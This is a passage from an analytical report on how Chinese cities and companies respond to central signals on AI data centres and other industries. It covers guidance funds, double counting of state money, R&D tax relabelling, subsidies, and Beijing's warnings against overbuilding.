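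Cities tend to choose industries in which they already have an advantage, and richer cities with more capable governments are better at it. They also follow the choices of the governments above them. This was becoming less common until 2013, when the trend reversed. Three kinds of city follow most closely:

- less developed ones
- ones whose leaders have few connections to the government above
- ones whose leaders face the toughest competition for promotion

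Competition thus encourages leaders to copy their superiors, because following Beijing adds to their own records. It also discourages them from copying rivals, whose records would benefit. Luo and colleagues find that leaders with similar backgrounds, who are likely to compete for the same posts, avoid adopting each other's policies.

Local governments can follow Beijing's choice of industry without following its methods. Fang and colleagues find that local governments, especially in richer regions, try new policy tools first and that higher levels of government adopt them later. They also find that when a city's leader changes, the industries it supports often change too, and the new list tends to resemble the one in the new leader's previous city. If a city suddenly starts supporting computing, the reason may just be that its new party secretary came from a city that did.

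Cities that copy an industry from a pioneer often gain little, and sometimes do worse than if they had not. They are worse than pioneers at choosing the industry, the policy tools and how to carry out the policy, and more inclined to follow the government above them. Industrial policies in general bring companies subsidies, tax breaks and easier finance, which draw in many new companies, but the effect on productivity is mixed. A large number of companies in a promoted industry is therefore weak evidence that the promotion worked.

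### What obedience does to the evidence

The more local officials gain from obeying the centre, the more their spending reflects what the centre has said rather than whether anybody needs the project. Suppose that 30 of 100 cities are well suited to AI data centres and the other 70 are not.

| | Suited cities that build | Unsuited cities that build | Suited share of builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little reward for obedience | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 72% |
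| Large reward for obedience, after a signal | 27 of 30 (90%) | 56 of 70 (80%) | 33% |

When officials gain little from obedience, a city suited to a data centre is six times as likely to build one as an unsuited city. This number is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. At a ratio of six, a new data centre is good evidence that the city suits it. When the reward for obedience is large, the ratio falls to 1.1, and a new data centre barely raises the probability that the city is suited above 30%, the share of all cities that are.

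The same numbers show why mass building is good evidence of a signal from the centre. If only 25 cities would have built without a signal, an observer who counts 83 that built can be fairly sure the centre sent one.

Anyone can read the centre's documents, so local spending is useful mainly as evidence of which signals officials took seriously. Beijing issues far more directives than any city could carry out, and city leaders have good reason to work out which ones their superiors will check. Their spending still doesn't establish strategic intent, because a leadership can reward officials for pursuing a goal without being willing to give up much for it.

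Looking at money instead of statements only partly solves the problem. Luo and colleagues repeated their comparison using only policies that promised subsidies to local companies, in case the others were merely symbolic. The gap in fit between top-down and local policies was the same. Cities were evidently willing to promise money for industries that didn't suit them, though they may not have paid it.

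A city's choice of industries is more informative when it goes against the incentive to please the central government. A city that backed an industry years before the centre did must have had its own reason, and a city that leaves a fashionable industry out of its plan gives up a chance to win the centre's approval.

### The city plans for 2026–30

The latest five-year plans offer a test. Researchers at the Chinese business outlet Yicai counted the emerging and future industries that cities named in 291 published plans. 秦 (2026), in *壹快评｜257座城市要搞低空经济，怎么看？*, and 赛格大道 report these totals:

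| Industry | Cities that name it | Share of the 291 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Low-altitude economy | 257 | 88% |
| High-end equipment | 217 | 75% |
| New materials | 212 | 73% |
| AI | 119 | 41% |
| Semiconductors | 113 | 39% |
| Digital economy | 92 | 32% |

The low-altitude economy fits the obedience account very well. Only 23 cities named it in their plans for 2021–25. The central government then put it in its annual work report three years running and promoted it to an "emerging pillar" industry in 2026. All 31 provincial-level plans now include it, according to 淡 and 刘's *城市低空经济50强再洗牌* (2026).

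The case that so many cities need it is much weaker. Ordinary cities find it hard to obtain airspace, aircraft makers or trained staff. Among the industries that the same plans list as supporting output and jobs today, food processing is the most common, with 149 cities, followed by modern agriculture with 145. Kong (2026), in *Taking Off*, expects passenger services to grow only gradually while safety, infrastructure and economics mature. Even the official forecasts need checking. 淡 and 刘 cite the aviation regulator's estimate that the market will grow from 1.5 trillion yuan in 2025 to 3.5 trillion in 2035. They put this growth at over 30% a year, but the two totals imply about 9%.

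秦 thinks local leaders face real pressure, because a city that ignores a central signal may lose out in the next round of funding and performance reviews, while one that follows it at least appears to keep up. But many of the ambitions in city plans may never be carried out. The 285 cities with plans for both periods dropped an average of about eight industries after five years, nearly half of those listed, and added about eight new ones. Listing an industry in a city plan is a weak commitment, certainly weaker than the policies Luo and colleagues counted, which governments reported having carried out. The 257 cities are therefore not directly comparable with the 30 or so prefectures that a central policy typically reaches.

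AI fits the account less well, because only 41% of cities named it, and most should have if they simply repeated whatever the centre favoured. Some may have judged that they had no chance in AI. Others probably treat it as a tool for all their industries, which a count of industries would miss. 张, 崔 and 狄 (2026) studied the wording of the provincial plans in *拆解了31省市超200万字的“十五五”规划文本，我们发现了这些“热词”* and found that AI was a prominent term in most of them, which supports the second explanation. The plan that gave AI the largest share of its text came from Guangxi, a southern region that isn't one of China's main technology centres but hopes to become an AI gateway to South-East Asia.

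The city counts seem to depend on how new the signal is and how cheaply a city can respond to it. If they ranked national priorities, the leadership would care twice as much about drones and light aircraft as about AI, which hardly anyone who follows Chinese policy believes.

Still, 119 cities is a lot for an industry that depends on scarce chips and specialists. To find out how many have a real basis for it, a researcher could apply the investment measure to each city and check what share of its private investment went into AI before the signal. The researcher could also check when each city joined, because the evidence from Fang and colleagues suggests that the last to join are the most likely to get disappointing results.

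The central government doesn't necessarily want every locality to invest in the same industries. Xi Jinping has warned against this, and in November an NDRC official said that some places were following trends and crowding into the industries of the future, according to 祝's *事关万亿新兴支柱产业动向，发改委最新定调* (2026). When localities crowd in this way, total national investment may well be larger than the leadership would have chosen.

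### How a capability becomes a building

These incentives help explain how Beijing's goal of self-reliant computing becomes the construction goal that 赛格大道 describes. A mayor controls or can at least influence land, permits, electricity and borrowing by the city's investment company, but he can't design a better chip or persuade programmers to write software for it. He also needs results to report within a year or two, in units that his superiors can compare across cities and add up into a provincial total. Money invested, racks and petaflops meet these requirements. A building also gives officials an opening ceremony that the local news will cover.

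Suppose one city spends 1 billion yuan on a data centre full of Chinese chips that nobody rents, and another spends 200 million on engineers who adapt popular software to work on existing Chinese chips. The second has probably done more for China's ability to do without foreign technology, but officials in the first can report five times as much investment, a new building and a large number of petaflops. Low utilisation hardly affects their report, because it covers what the city built.

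Governments and companies put out 458 tenders for AI data centres in 2024, by 赛格大道's count. Projects have reached places as small as Dong'e, a county in Shandong that planned a 1.5 billion yuan computing centre. Work on a centre in Guangzhou stopped early in 2026 because the developer ran out of money, but in July builders started on a 5.1 billion yuan centre in Qingyang, one of the national hubs. Its first phase has 8,860 racks and is designed for 100,000 chips. That month an investment company owned by the city of Jinan, in a different part of the country, set out to build to the same 100,000-chip standard. It seems likelier that both cities chose a round number their superiors would recognise than that they needed exactly the same size for different customers.

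Qingyang's place on the national map makes its project better evidence of a central goal than Dong'e's, but we can infer little from it about whether Qingyang needs 100,000 chips. The largest clusters take six to eight years to pay for themselves, while local leaders serve nominal five-year terms that often end early. The official who opens a cluster will therefore rarely have to explain how it turned out.

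Construction targets may also suit the central government better than this account implies. If leaders accept idle machines for the sake of security, they can let many cities build data centres and see which ones succeed. If superiors began to rank cities by the card-hours that customers pay for, empty data centres would count against mayors. That change would suggest that leaders had become less willing to accept idle machines.

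Some targets already measure something other than construction. In *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), 重庆市人民政府 (Chongqing's government) wants AI and related core industries to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030, and the use of new AI devices and agents to pass 90%. The 90% target repeats, nearly word for word, the national goal in the State Council's "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025, so it is almost useless as evidence of what Chongqing itself needs. But a city that seriously tried to meet it would do better to help local companies use AI than to build another server hall.

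## Follow the state money and how companies adapt to it

Few Chinese cities can pay for a big data centre or a chip factory out of their own budgets. Many turn to government guidance funds, which bring in other investors. The enormous sums that officials announce for these funds far overstate what the state has spent. Companies have also learned to collect state support for things they were already doing.

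### How a guidance fund works

A ministry, province or city creates the fund and announces a fundraising target. It contributes part of the target from its budget, usually 20–30%, and looks for outside investors to supply the rest. Officials call this outside money "social capital". *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), which draws on hundreds of Chinese documents, found that much of it comes from state-owned companies and state banks, though many readers take the term to mean private capital. Auditors in Shandong examined four provincial funds and found that the government and provincial state companies had supplied 80.5% of the money. The Big Fund, the national fund for semiconductors, had no private investors in its first phase.

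Most guidance funds are limited partnerships, like venture capital funds elsewhere. The investors (limited partners) put in money and share the gains and losses, while a manager (the general partner) picks the investments. The manager may be an office the government created to run the fund, a state-owned investment company or a hired professional. Officials often keep some control even when they hire a professional. In a 2019 survey by the research firm Zero2IPO, government departments had the final say on investments in 29% of funds and seats on the investment committee in 25%.

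Some funds buy shares in companies or pay for factories directly. Others invest in further funds, called sub-funds, whose managers then choose the companies.

Sponsors can attract outside investors to guidance funds by giving up their own returns or promising to absorb losses. State companies have another reason to join. A former senior official quoted by Luong and colleagues points out that their executives can defend a loss in a guidance fund by saying they were following policy, but would have to answer for the same loss in a commercial fund. A state company's stake in an AI fund may therefore have little to do with its views on AI.

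Local sponsors also want the money spent at home. They used to require funds to invest about 70% locally. By 2017, according to a consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds, many required 50% and some required 40%. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a 1 billion yuan fund that must invest half its money there. Local companies get 500 million yuan, or 2.5 yuan for every yuan the city put in. That is a good deal for the city, even if the industry's best companies are elsewhere and get nothing.

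The rule is hard to satisfy in a place with few suitable companies. One research firm found that many regions had set up AI funds despite having hardly any AI companies, and that some local managers bought into businesses that barely qualified. The model works better when a city starts from a company instead of an industry. Officials in Weifang, Shandong, knew of a local gearbox maker that couldn't afford a production line, and built a fund around it with 13 million yuan in equity and 100 million in debt.

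### Targets, money raised and money invested

A fund has at least three sizes, and press reports usually give the largest.

| Figure | What it counts | Best available numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the sponsor hopes to raise | 11 trillion yuan across 1,741 funds in early 2020; 10.18 trillion across 1,849 funds in 2021 |
| Raised | What investors have put up | 4.76 trillion yuan in early 2020 |
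| Invested | What the fund has passed on to companies or sub-funds | By 2021, 34% of funds had made at least one investment |

In early 2020, China's government guidance funds had raised 43% of their combined target, according to Luong and colleagues. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) reports that by 2021 only 26% of funds had reached their own targets, and another 61% were still raising money. Both studies used data from Zero2IPO.

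The 34% figure is probably too low. National auditors checked 36 funds in 11 provinces and found that six (17%) had never invested, whereas Wei and colleagues found no investment by about 66%. Zero2IPO's database is the most complete available, but it misses some deals, and funds that are still raising money may not have started investing. The target totals are also questionable, since the combined target fell by 0.8 trillion yuan between the two counts even though the number of funds rose.

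Nobody disputes that the gap is large, and local politics explains much of it. A city leader can show enthusiasm for a national priority by announcing a big target, which carries no risk. Spending the money is riskier, because an official whose fund loses state assets may be accused of mismanagement. One private equity executive told Wei and colleagues that local governments on the coast can mobilise up to 70% of a fund's target, while some in the north contribute no more than 10% and leave the manager to raise the rest. The NDRC's scoring system for funds, introduced in 2018, also contributes to the gap. While a fund is investing, half of its score depends on policy performance, such as how much outside capital it attracts. Financial results count only when the fund winds up.

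A change of leadership can stop a fund. In 2016 Guiyang, the capital of the poor south-western province of Guizhou, set up a big data fund with a state-backed insurance fund, which was to contribute 20–30 billion yuan over two years. The partners expected to attract a total of 100–150 billion yuan. Chen Min'er, the provincial leader who had championed big data, moved to Chongqing in 2017, and by 2021 Zero2IPO had not recorded a single investment by the fund. Yet Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Apple chose to store data in Guizhou, which had cheap electricity, a mild climate and generous tax breaks. The fund's target was a very poor guide to state spending, even though the data centres did arrive.

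The boom in guidance funds between 2015 and 2018 also had causes unrelated to technology. The central government was promoting the funds while restricting other ways local governments had been spending, and officials copied one another. Part of the growth was therefore old local spending under a new name.

### One yuan, several funds

A second problem is that when funds invest in other funds, the same money is counted more than once, because each fund reports its full size. Suppose the central government puts 10 billion yuan into a national fund, which invests all of it in a provincial fund. The province adds 10 billion, and the provincial fund invests the full 20 billion in a city fund, to which state banks add another 10 billion. The three funds report a total of 60 billion yuan, although only 30 billion was contributed.

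| Fund | From the fund above | New money | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | – | 10bn | 10bn |
| Provincial | 10bn | 10bn | 20bn |
| City | 20bn | 10bn | 30bn |
| Total | 30bn | 30bn | 60bn |

Adding up the reported sizes gives 60 billion yuan, but only 30 billion exists, because the sum counts the centre's money three times, the province's twice and the banks' once. If the city fund then invests its 30 billion in a company that spends it on servers, adding the company's capex brings the total to 90 billion. If the city fund has invested only 12 billion, the total is an even larger multiple of what companies have received.

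Real chains of state funds look much like this. In 2015 the central government launched a fund for emerging industries with a target of 40 billion yuan. One of its main sub-funds, created in 2017, raised about 18 billion yuan from the finance ministry, a state investment company, a state bank and others, and invested 4.5 billion yuan in sub-funds of its own. To avoid double counting, an analyst should count either the new money entering at each level or the money that reaches companies, and never add fund sizes to companies' capital spending.

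### Managers who would rather not have the state as an investor

State investors dominate the market for shares in unlisted companies. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) found that about half of the active investors in 2015–19 were at least partly state-owned, and that these invested about six times as much on average as the private ones, which works out at roughly 86% of the money. *Balancing Safety, Returns and Local Economic Benefits* (Yue, 2025) likewise puts the proportion from government funds at over 80%.

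In 2019, Colonnelli and colleagues ran an experiment with Zero2IPO to test whether fund managers want this money. They asked 688 managers to rate 20 made-up investors from 1 to 10. Zero2IPO promised to use the answers to introduce each manager to suitable real investors, so the managers had a reason to be honest. The researchers randomly varied each investor's size, location, government ties and other features, so differences in size or location could not explain a lower score for state investors. They also told managers to assume that each investor was already interested in them.

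Government ties lowered an investor's score by 0.11 points, from an average of about 6.4. The researchers estimate from this that a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid a state investor. The dollar figure makes a mild dislike sound strong because it depends on how much managers value a larger investor, and they didn't value size much either. An investor that had placed at least 1 billion yuan in the market scored only 0.15 points higher.

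The differences between groups are more telling:

- Ties to the central government lowered the score by 0.33 points and ties to a province by 0.11. Local ties made no clear difference.
- Private managers accounted for all of the dislike, and those with the best results disliked state investors most. State-owned managers didn't mind them.

In a follow-up survey of 361 of the managers in 2021, the main drawback of state money was political interference in decisions and the main benefit was better support from local government, according to SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*. That benefit fits the pattern by level of government, since a city can speed up a permit or cut a tax bill for a young company, while a ministry in Beijing has less to offer it day to day.

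Managers have another reason to accept state money even if they dislike it, because having one state investor makes it easier to find another. When the researchers asked 312 investors to rate made-up managers, nothing raised a manager's score more than already having a government investor.

The venture firm Dingxing Quantum now gets 90% of its capital from state investors, and its founder has taken on work like that of a city official who recruits companies, according to Caixin Global's *Over 80% of First-Tier Market Is State-Owned* (2024). If a fund manager in this position backs an AI company on condition that it opens an office in a certain city, the investment is evidence of what the city wants. It is weak evidence of the manager's view of AI, and even weaker evidence of Beijing's.

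State-owned managers also earned lower returns, with a median of about 23% a year against 31% for private ones. Returns alone can't show whether the state is accepting lower profits for the sake of policy or its managers are worse at picking companies.

### What the 2025 rules tried to stop

In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) issued guiding opinions with 25 measures for all government investment funds. They targeted local governments that used funds to poach companies and talent from their neighbours, incompetent or overcautious managers, and officials who interfered in individual investments. The measures are also meant to stop funds from competing to do the same thing and from crowding out private capital, according to Xinhua's *China to promote high-quality development of government investment funds* (2025). According to KrASIA's *How will China’s government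 investment funds evolve under new guidelines?*, governments may no longer create a fund just to attract companies to their area, and they should judge funds over longer periods and tolerate some losses.

A year later the NDRC issued trial rules for evaluating where the funds invest. Xinhua's *China issues government investment fund evaluation rules* (2026) reports that the rules call for funds to align with national industrial policy and for national and local funds to coordinate more closely. Caixin Global's *China Overhauls State Investment Rules in Push for Tech Efficiency* (2026) describes a sector still full of redundant projects, wasteful competition between regions and investments at odds with Beijing's goals. The first set of rules had evidently not solved these problems within a year, though that is a short time for funds that invest over many years.

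The rules are good evidence that the central government did not want much of what local funds had been doing, so those funds' spending before 2025 is a poor guide to what it wanted. The rules will also make later spending harder to interpret. If the NDRC scores local funds on how well they match national policy, more of them will invest in AI whether or not their cities are suited to it, for the same reason that obedient mayors build data centres.

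### Ordinary costs reported as research

Companies adapt to rules as readily as officials do. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best measurement of this, using manufacturers' tax records to study a tax cut for high-tech companies. A company that qualifies pays 15% tax on its profits instead of the normal rate, which was 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. To qualify, it must spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D). A 2008 reform set the minimum at 6% for companies with sales under 50 million yuan, 4% for those with 50–200 million and 3% for larger ones. New rules in 2016 lowered the 6% minimum to 5%.

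A company with sales of 100 million yuan, a profit of 10 million and research spending of 3 million would need to spend another 1 million on research to qualify.

| What the company does | Profit before tax | Tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays below the minimum | 10m | 2.5m (25%) | 7.5m |
| Spends 1m more on research | 9m | 1.35m (15%) | 7.65m |
| Relabels 1m of office costs as research | 10m | 1.5m (15%) | 8.5m |

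The extra research pays for itself even if nothing comes of it. Relabelling pays much better, provided that nobody finds out.

Chen and colleagues found many companies reporting research spending just above the minimum needed for the tax cut. To check that the tax cut was the cause, they looked at companies that had no reason to aim for the minimum until the rules changed in 2008. They estimate that the policy raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25% among large companies, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

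The researchers then examined how much of this was real. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, so a company can easily relabel a manager's salary or an office bill as research. Other administrative costs fell sharply, as a share of sales, at exactly the minimum. They would have had no reason to fall there if companies had simply done more research. The researchers fitted a model of companies' choices to these patterns and estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled administrative costs and the rest was real. They found no sign that companies were also manipulating their sales figures. Companies have to pass an audit to qualify, and tax offices keep copies of invoices between companies, which makes it hard to invent a cost.

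No comparable estimate exists for AI. But the conditions are similar wherever officials reward a label that is easy to apply, and a company can describe an ordinary server room as AI infrastructure or a software upgrade as an AI project. An analyst should be most suspicious when a company's AI spending jumps in the year a subsidy begins while its total spending hardly moves.

### The tools now used for AI

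Support for AI comes in several forms, and the headline amount means something different in each.

**Compute vouchers** pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Local governments have offered them since 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu are more generous than places such as Kunming, according to *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, a commentary in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute. If a start-up pays 600,000 yuan of a 1 million yuan bill and the city pays the rest, the start-up has shown only that the computing is worth 600,000 yuan to it. The data centre still records 1 million yuan of sales and counts all the rented card-hours as used. Vouchers therefore raise the utilisation figures that analysts use to judge demand, and analysts comparing two cities should check how much of the use each city paid for.

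**Cheap power** goes to data centres that use Chinese chips, at a discount of up to 50%. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia as provinces that reportedly offer it. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, and a half-price tariff offsets the extra cost for any chip that uses up to twice as much. The Strategist treats the discount as a sign of weak demand for computing, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason, because a province that only wanted fuller data centres would offer cheap power to all of them.

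The electricity discount is small compared with the price of the equipment. If all 9 billion kilowatt-hours that Ulanqab's computing industry will use in 2026 qualified, at a normal price of 0.4 yuan each, the discount would total 1.8 billion yuan a year. Builders there had already spent 30.4 billion yuan by mid-November, mostly before buying any chips.

Tao reports that new, stricter guidelines require any data centre with government support to use only Chinese chips, and that some projects already under way have to replace their foreign ones. Private companies that use their own money have more freedom, and Rhodium Group expects shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip from August 2026 to add to their spending.

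**Bank lending programmes** have the most misleading headline figures. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years for companies in the AI supply chain. In May the central bank raised the amount it lends cheaply to banks for technology and equipment loans from 500 billion to 800 billion yuan. But companies have to repay loans, so the subsidy is only the discount on the interest, plus any losses the state covers. A company that borrows 100 million yuan at one percentage point below the market rate gets a subsidy of 1 million yuan a year. Bank of China may also count loans it would have made anyway towards its promise, much as companies relabel office costs.

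**National funds** come closest to being the central government's own money. The national AI industry fund, set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the third phase of the Big Fund, so adding the two funds together double-counts that money. Even if the AI fund spent everything in one year, its spending would equal about 6% of the capex that Rhodium Group's 13 companies plan for 2026.

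In March 2025, the NDRC announced a larger national venture capital fund that would run for 20 years and aim to attract almost 1 trillion yuan. It began in December 2025 with three regional funds of just over 50 billion yuan each, which together make up about 15% of the target. AI will get only part of the money, because the fund also covers fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen. The 20-year life suggests that the central government is willing to wait longer for returns than most mayors would be.

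### What a subsidy reveals about the giver and the taker

A company that builds a data centre for 1 billion yuan with its own money must expect to gain at least 1 billion from it. If the city pays 300 million of the cost, the company need only expect 700 million. In general:

least the company expects to gain = cost of the project − subsidy

The larger the subsidy, the weaker the project is as evidence that the company believes in it, and a fully subsidised data centre is almost no evidence at all. The company may also benefit mainly from cheap land or the mayor's goodwill rather than from computing.

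The same reasoning applies to a government that gives money, but only if the government bears the cost itself. If it pays 300 million yuan, it must expect at least that much benefit, though the benefit may be a promotion for an official. So the analyst needs to know who pays and what the recipient has to do in return.

| Support | Who mainly bears the cost | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|
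| Compute voucher | The city | Rent computing power |
| Half-price electricity | Apparently the province | Use Chinese chips |
| Research tax cut | The centre, which gets 60% of corporate income tax | Report enough research |
| Cheap bank loan | The bank, and the state if borrowers fail | Repay it |
| Investment by a national fund | The central budget, state companies and state banks | Hand over shares |

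Some analysts reply that a government would not keep paying expensive subsidies for something it didn't care about. This is a good argument when the centre has actually spent its own money and could have spent it on something else it wanted. It is much weaker for a city voucher, which shows the city's priorities rather than the centre's, and it fails for a fund like Guiyang's, which has a huge target and no recorded investments. It also has to allow for money that may come back, because a fund that buys shares is meant to sell them at a profit.

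By that standard, the most revealing measure is the requirement that state-supported data centres remove foreign chips, even though it costs the budget very little. Officials are giving up computing power that the country is short of to create customers for Chinese chipmakers. A leadership that mainly wanted the best AI models as soon as possible would have let those centres keep the better chips. The requirement is therefore fairly strong evidence that self-sufficiency in chips comes first, at least where public money is involved. The size of the electricity discount is much weaker evidence, since provinces could afford it without giving up anything important.

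State spending can still be evidence of what a government wants even when some of it is wasted. Some of the money behind the research tax cut went to companies that had only relabelled office expenses as research. In 2008 the central government moved certification from local science offices to national ministries working with the tax authorities, which made cheating harder. It kept the 15% rate, though the advantage over other companies shrank because the normal rate fell to 25%. A government that keeps paying for research after tightening the checks probably does want the research, even if some companies still cheat.

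## Compare local building with Beijing's plans and warnings

Beijing's signals can set off more spending than Beijing wanted. If it then begins to restrain that spending, the spending overstates what Beijing wanted. To apply this test, an analyst has to put plans, projects and warnings in chronological order, then find out what officials did about the projects they criticised.

Suppose a signal from the central government leads cities to plan 100 AI data centres with 1,000 chips each. The NDRC blocks 20 of them and has another 30 merged into three large ones. China ends up with 53 centres instead of 100, but with 80,000 of the 100,000 planned chips. Beijing wanted most of the computing power, just in fewer buildings. A speech against waste wouldn't show whether Beijing wanted less computing power or only fewer buildings.

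### Cheap electricity first, AI later

The data-centre boom grew out of a policy that was largely about energy. According to 文 and 王 (2025) in *算力风暴*, the NDRC and three other central agencies first used the name "East Data, West Computing" in a May 2021 document that designated the eight national hubs. The west's main attraction was cheap renewable power. Solar electricity there could cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist. The programme was under way before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the first western data centres can't have been a response to it.

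Planners tried to limit waste from the start by choosing only eight hubs and aiming for utilisation above 60%. But Shaanxi, a province with cheap power that was not among the eight, built 22 large data centres and three big data parks in the hope of becoming a hub later. Beijing had neither asked for these nor forbidden them.

After ChatGPT's release, local governments turned to AI. The central government encouraged them with the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued in 2023 by the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies, which called for AI to make up 35% of national computing power by 2025. Reuters found from procurement documents that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Pan's *Tech war* reports that Jixi, a coal-mining city in the far north-east, signed a 14 billion yuan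 deal for a data centre that would use only Chinese suppliers.

Official doubts came early too. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, which belongs to the NDRC, warned that many places were building what suppliers wanted to sell them. That July the NDRC and other agencies set out limits in *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), a plan for greener data centres:

- Developers should put new large data centres in the hubs' designated clusters first.
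- A city that already had a data centre over a year old, and whose racks were less than half full overall, should not normally plan new large ones.
- Hub regions should take at least 60% of new computing capacity by the end of 2025.
- Local governments should upgrade or merge small, inefficient centres.

These limits came a year before Xi Jinping's best-known warning. They told developers where to build and set no ceiling on the total.

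Some of the waste that officials later criticised followed from central policy. Pan reports that many government-backed projects had tacit orders to prefer Chinese chips, even though they were difficult to use. A local government that bought these chips and then couldn't find customers made a poor investment while doing roughly what Beijing wanted.

### The 2025 review and Xi's question

Early in 2025 the NDRC began a national review of the industry. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also planned to require proof of demand through an agreement with a buyer and a minimum utilisation rate. Reuters learned this from a document and from people familiar with the review, who did not give the thresholds.

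Shanghai's notice to local companies, *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), lists the information the central government wanted. Companies had to report every site they had built, begun or planned as of 31 March, along with its cost, rack occupancy, number of chips and the share of those chips made in China. The request for this last figure suggests that officials were worried about more than bad debts.

As the second part of the review, the industry ministry was working with the three state telecom companies on a national cloud service to sell spare computing power, with common standards for connecting the centres by 2028. This is weaker evidence of strategic intent than it looks, since an owner who regretted the boom would also try to rent out the machines.

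At a high-level party meeting in July 2025, Xi said local projects always seemed to involve AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. The Strategist quotes him as asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" He did not ask whether China as a whole needed more computing power. He also warned local leaders against making reckless investments and moving on before the debts came due.

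In late August the State Council published its "AI Plus" guideline, which promotes AI throughout the economy. Days later Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, told reporters that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and that each province should build on its own strengths. At the same briefing the NDRC promised more support for private AI companies. Fortune, carrying a Bloomberg report, took this as an attempt to steer the industry without slowing its overall progress. The timing supports that interpretation, because a government trying to slow the whole industry would be unlikely to issue the guideline that week.

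### The national network and its 4 trillion yuan

Most of Beijing's signals on computing in 2026 were encouraging. In March the government's annual work report listed very large AI clusters among new infrastructure projects (肖, *时代的选择，算电协同发展的现实约束与破解之道*, 2026). On 28 April the Politburo, the party's roughly two dozen top leaders, named computing as one of "six networks" to plan and build, alongside water, the power grid, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. In May, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia and called for Chinese hardware and software to become easy to use, not merely usable (Trivium China, *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout*, 2026).

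The computing network is meant to let a customer anywhere in China rent machines in any of the hubs. By the end of 2025, builders had laid 145 long-distance fibre lines around the hubs, and delays between hubs had fallen to 20 milliseconds or less. An NDRC spokeswoman gave these figures in June, according to 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). She also said market forces would be decisive in what companies build, while the government would coordinate and guide.

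On 31 July the NDRC gave an estimate, not a budget, of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030. The spokesman, Jiang Yi, attributed the figure to unnamed institutions and said that companies would do most of the investing, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026). He used firmer language for two of the other networks. 刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, reports that he described investment of more than 5 trillion yuan in the power grid and about 5 trillion in underground pipes as *planned*.

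The 4 trillion yuan averages 800 billion a year. Rhodium Group's forecast covers 13 companies that plan to spend 932 billion on AI in 2026 alone. The two figures don't cover exactly the same things, but companies could evidently account for the whole estimate without the central government sacrificing anything.

By late August, coverage was dropping some of the qualifications. CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026) (roughly, "Good news! 4 trillion yuan! Here comes an investment opportunity") still said that companies would do the investing, but it presented the sum as something the NDRC had made clear and did not mention the unnamed institutions. A local official who wanted to build could have used the report as justification.

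*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year, $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres running on 80% Chinese technology. At the exchange rate Rhodium Group uses, that is about 2 trillion yuan, half of the NDRC's figure. The draft may cover only part of what the NDRC's institutions counted, so adding the two figures could count the same investment twice. The 80% requirement is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than either total, provided the final plan keeps it.

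### Xi in Ulanqab, and the "entry ticket"

Xi's remarks on a visit to Ulanqab on 16 October 2026 support almost any view of the boom. *推动算力产业加速发展* (李 and 赵, 2026) reports that he said the computing industry was growing ever faster and had broad prospects. He told officials to run the finished projects efficiently and complete the later ones on schedule. But he also said that his greatest worry about China's leading new industries was disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in together and later rushes out together, and he criticised places that compete blindly without regard to their own conditions.

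Two news outlets then emphasized different parts of the remarks, and an analyst who had seen only one of their reports would have misjudged the visit. Two days later, CCTV's *内蒙古之行，总书记考察算力产业有何深意？* (2026), a commentary on the deeper meaning of the visit, quoted the instruction to complete projects but left out the worry. 曾's *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (2026), published the same day by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, led with the worry and called it a rare warning.

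Ulanqab is part of a national hub and has signed for roughly twenty times the capacity it is running, so it would have been an obvious place for Xi to ask for less if he had thought the national total far too high. He instead asked for the remaining projects to be finished on time, though that probably doesn't commit him to everything the city has signed for.

On 25 November, Study Times, the newspaper of the party school that trains senior officials, opened an article, *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026), with the warning half of his remarks. The article describes places that wanted an "entry ticket" to the AI industry and secured land and resources before thinking about customers. Local state companies bought low-end and mid-range chips that could not meet the demands of large models. It warns that if these computing centres never earn money, they will burden local state finances with debt for years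 and could become a financial risk.

The article proposes stricter approval and registration of projects, tight control of inefficient ones outside the hubs, and an orderly rollout of large clusters. It also predicts that the industry will keep growing. Study Times does not make policy, but a party newspaper would be unlikely to print these proposals if they contradicted the leadership's line.

### Blaming local incentives

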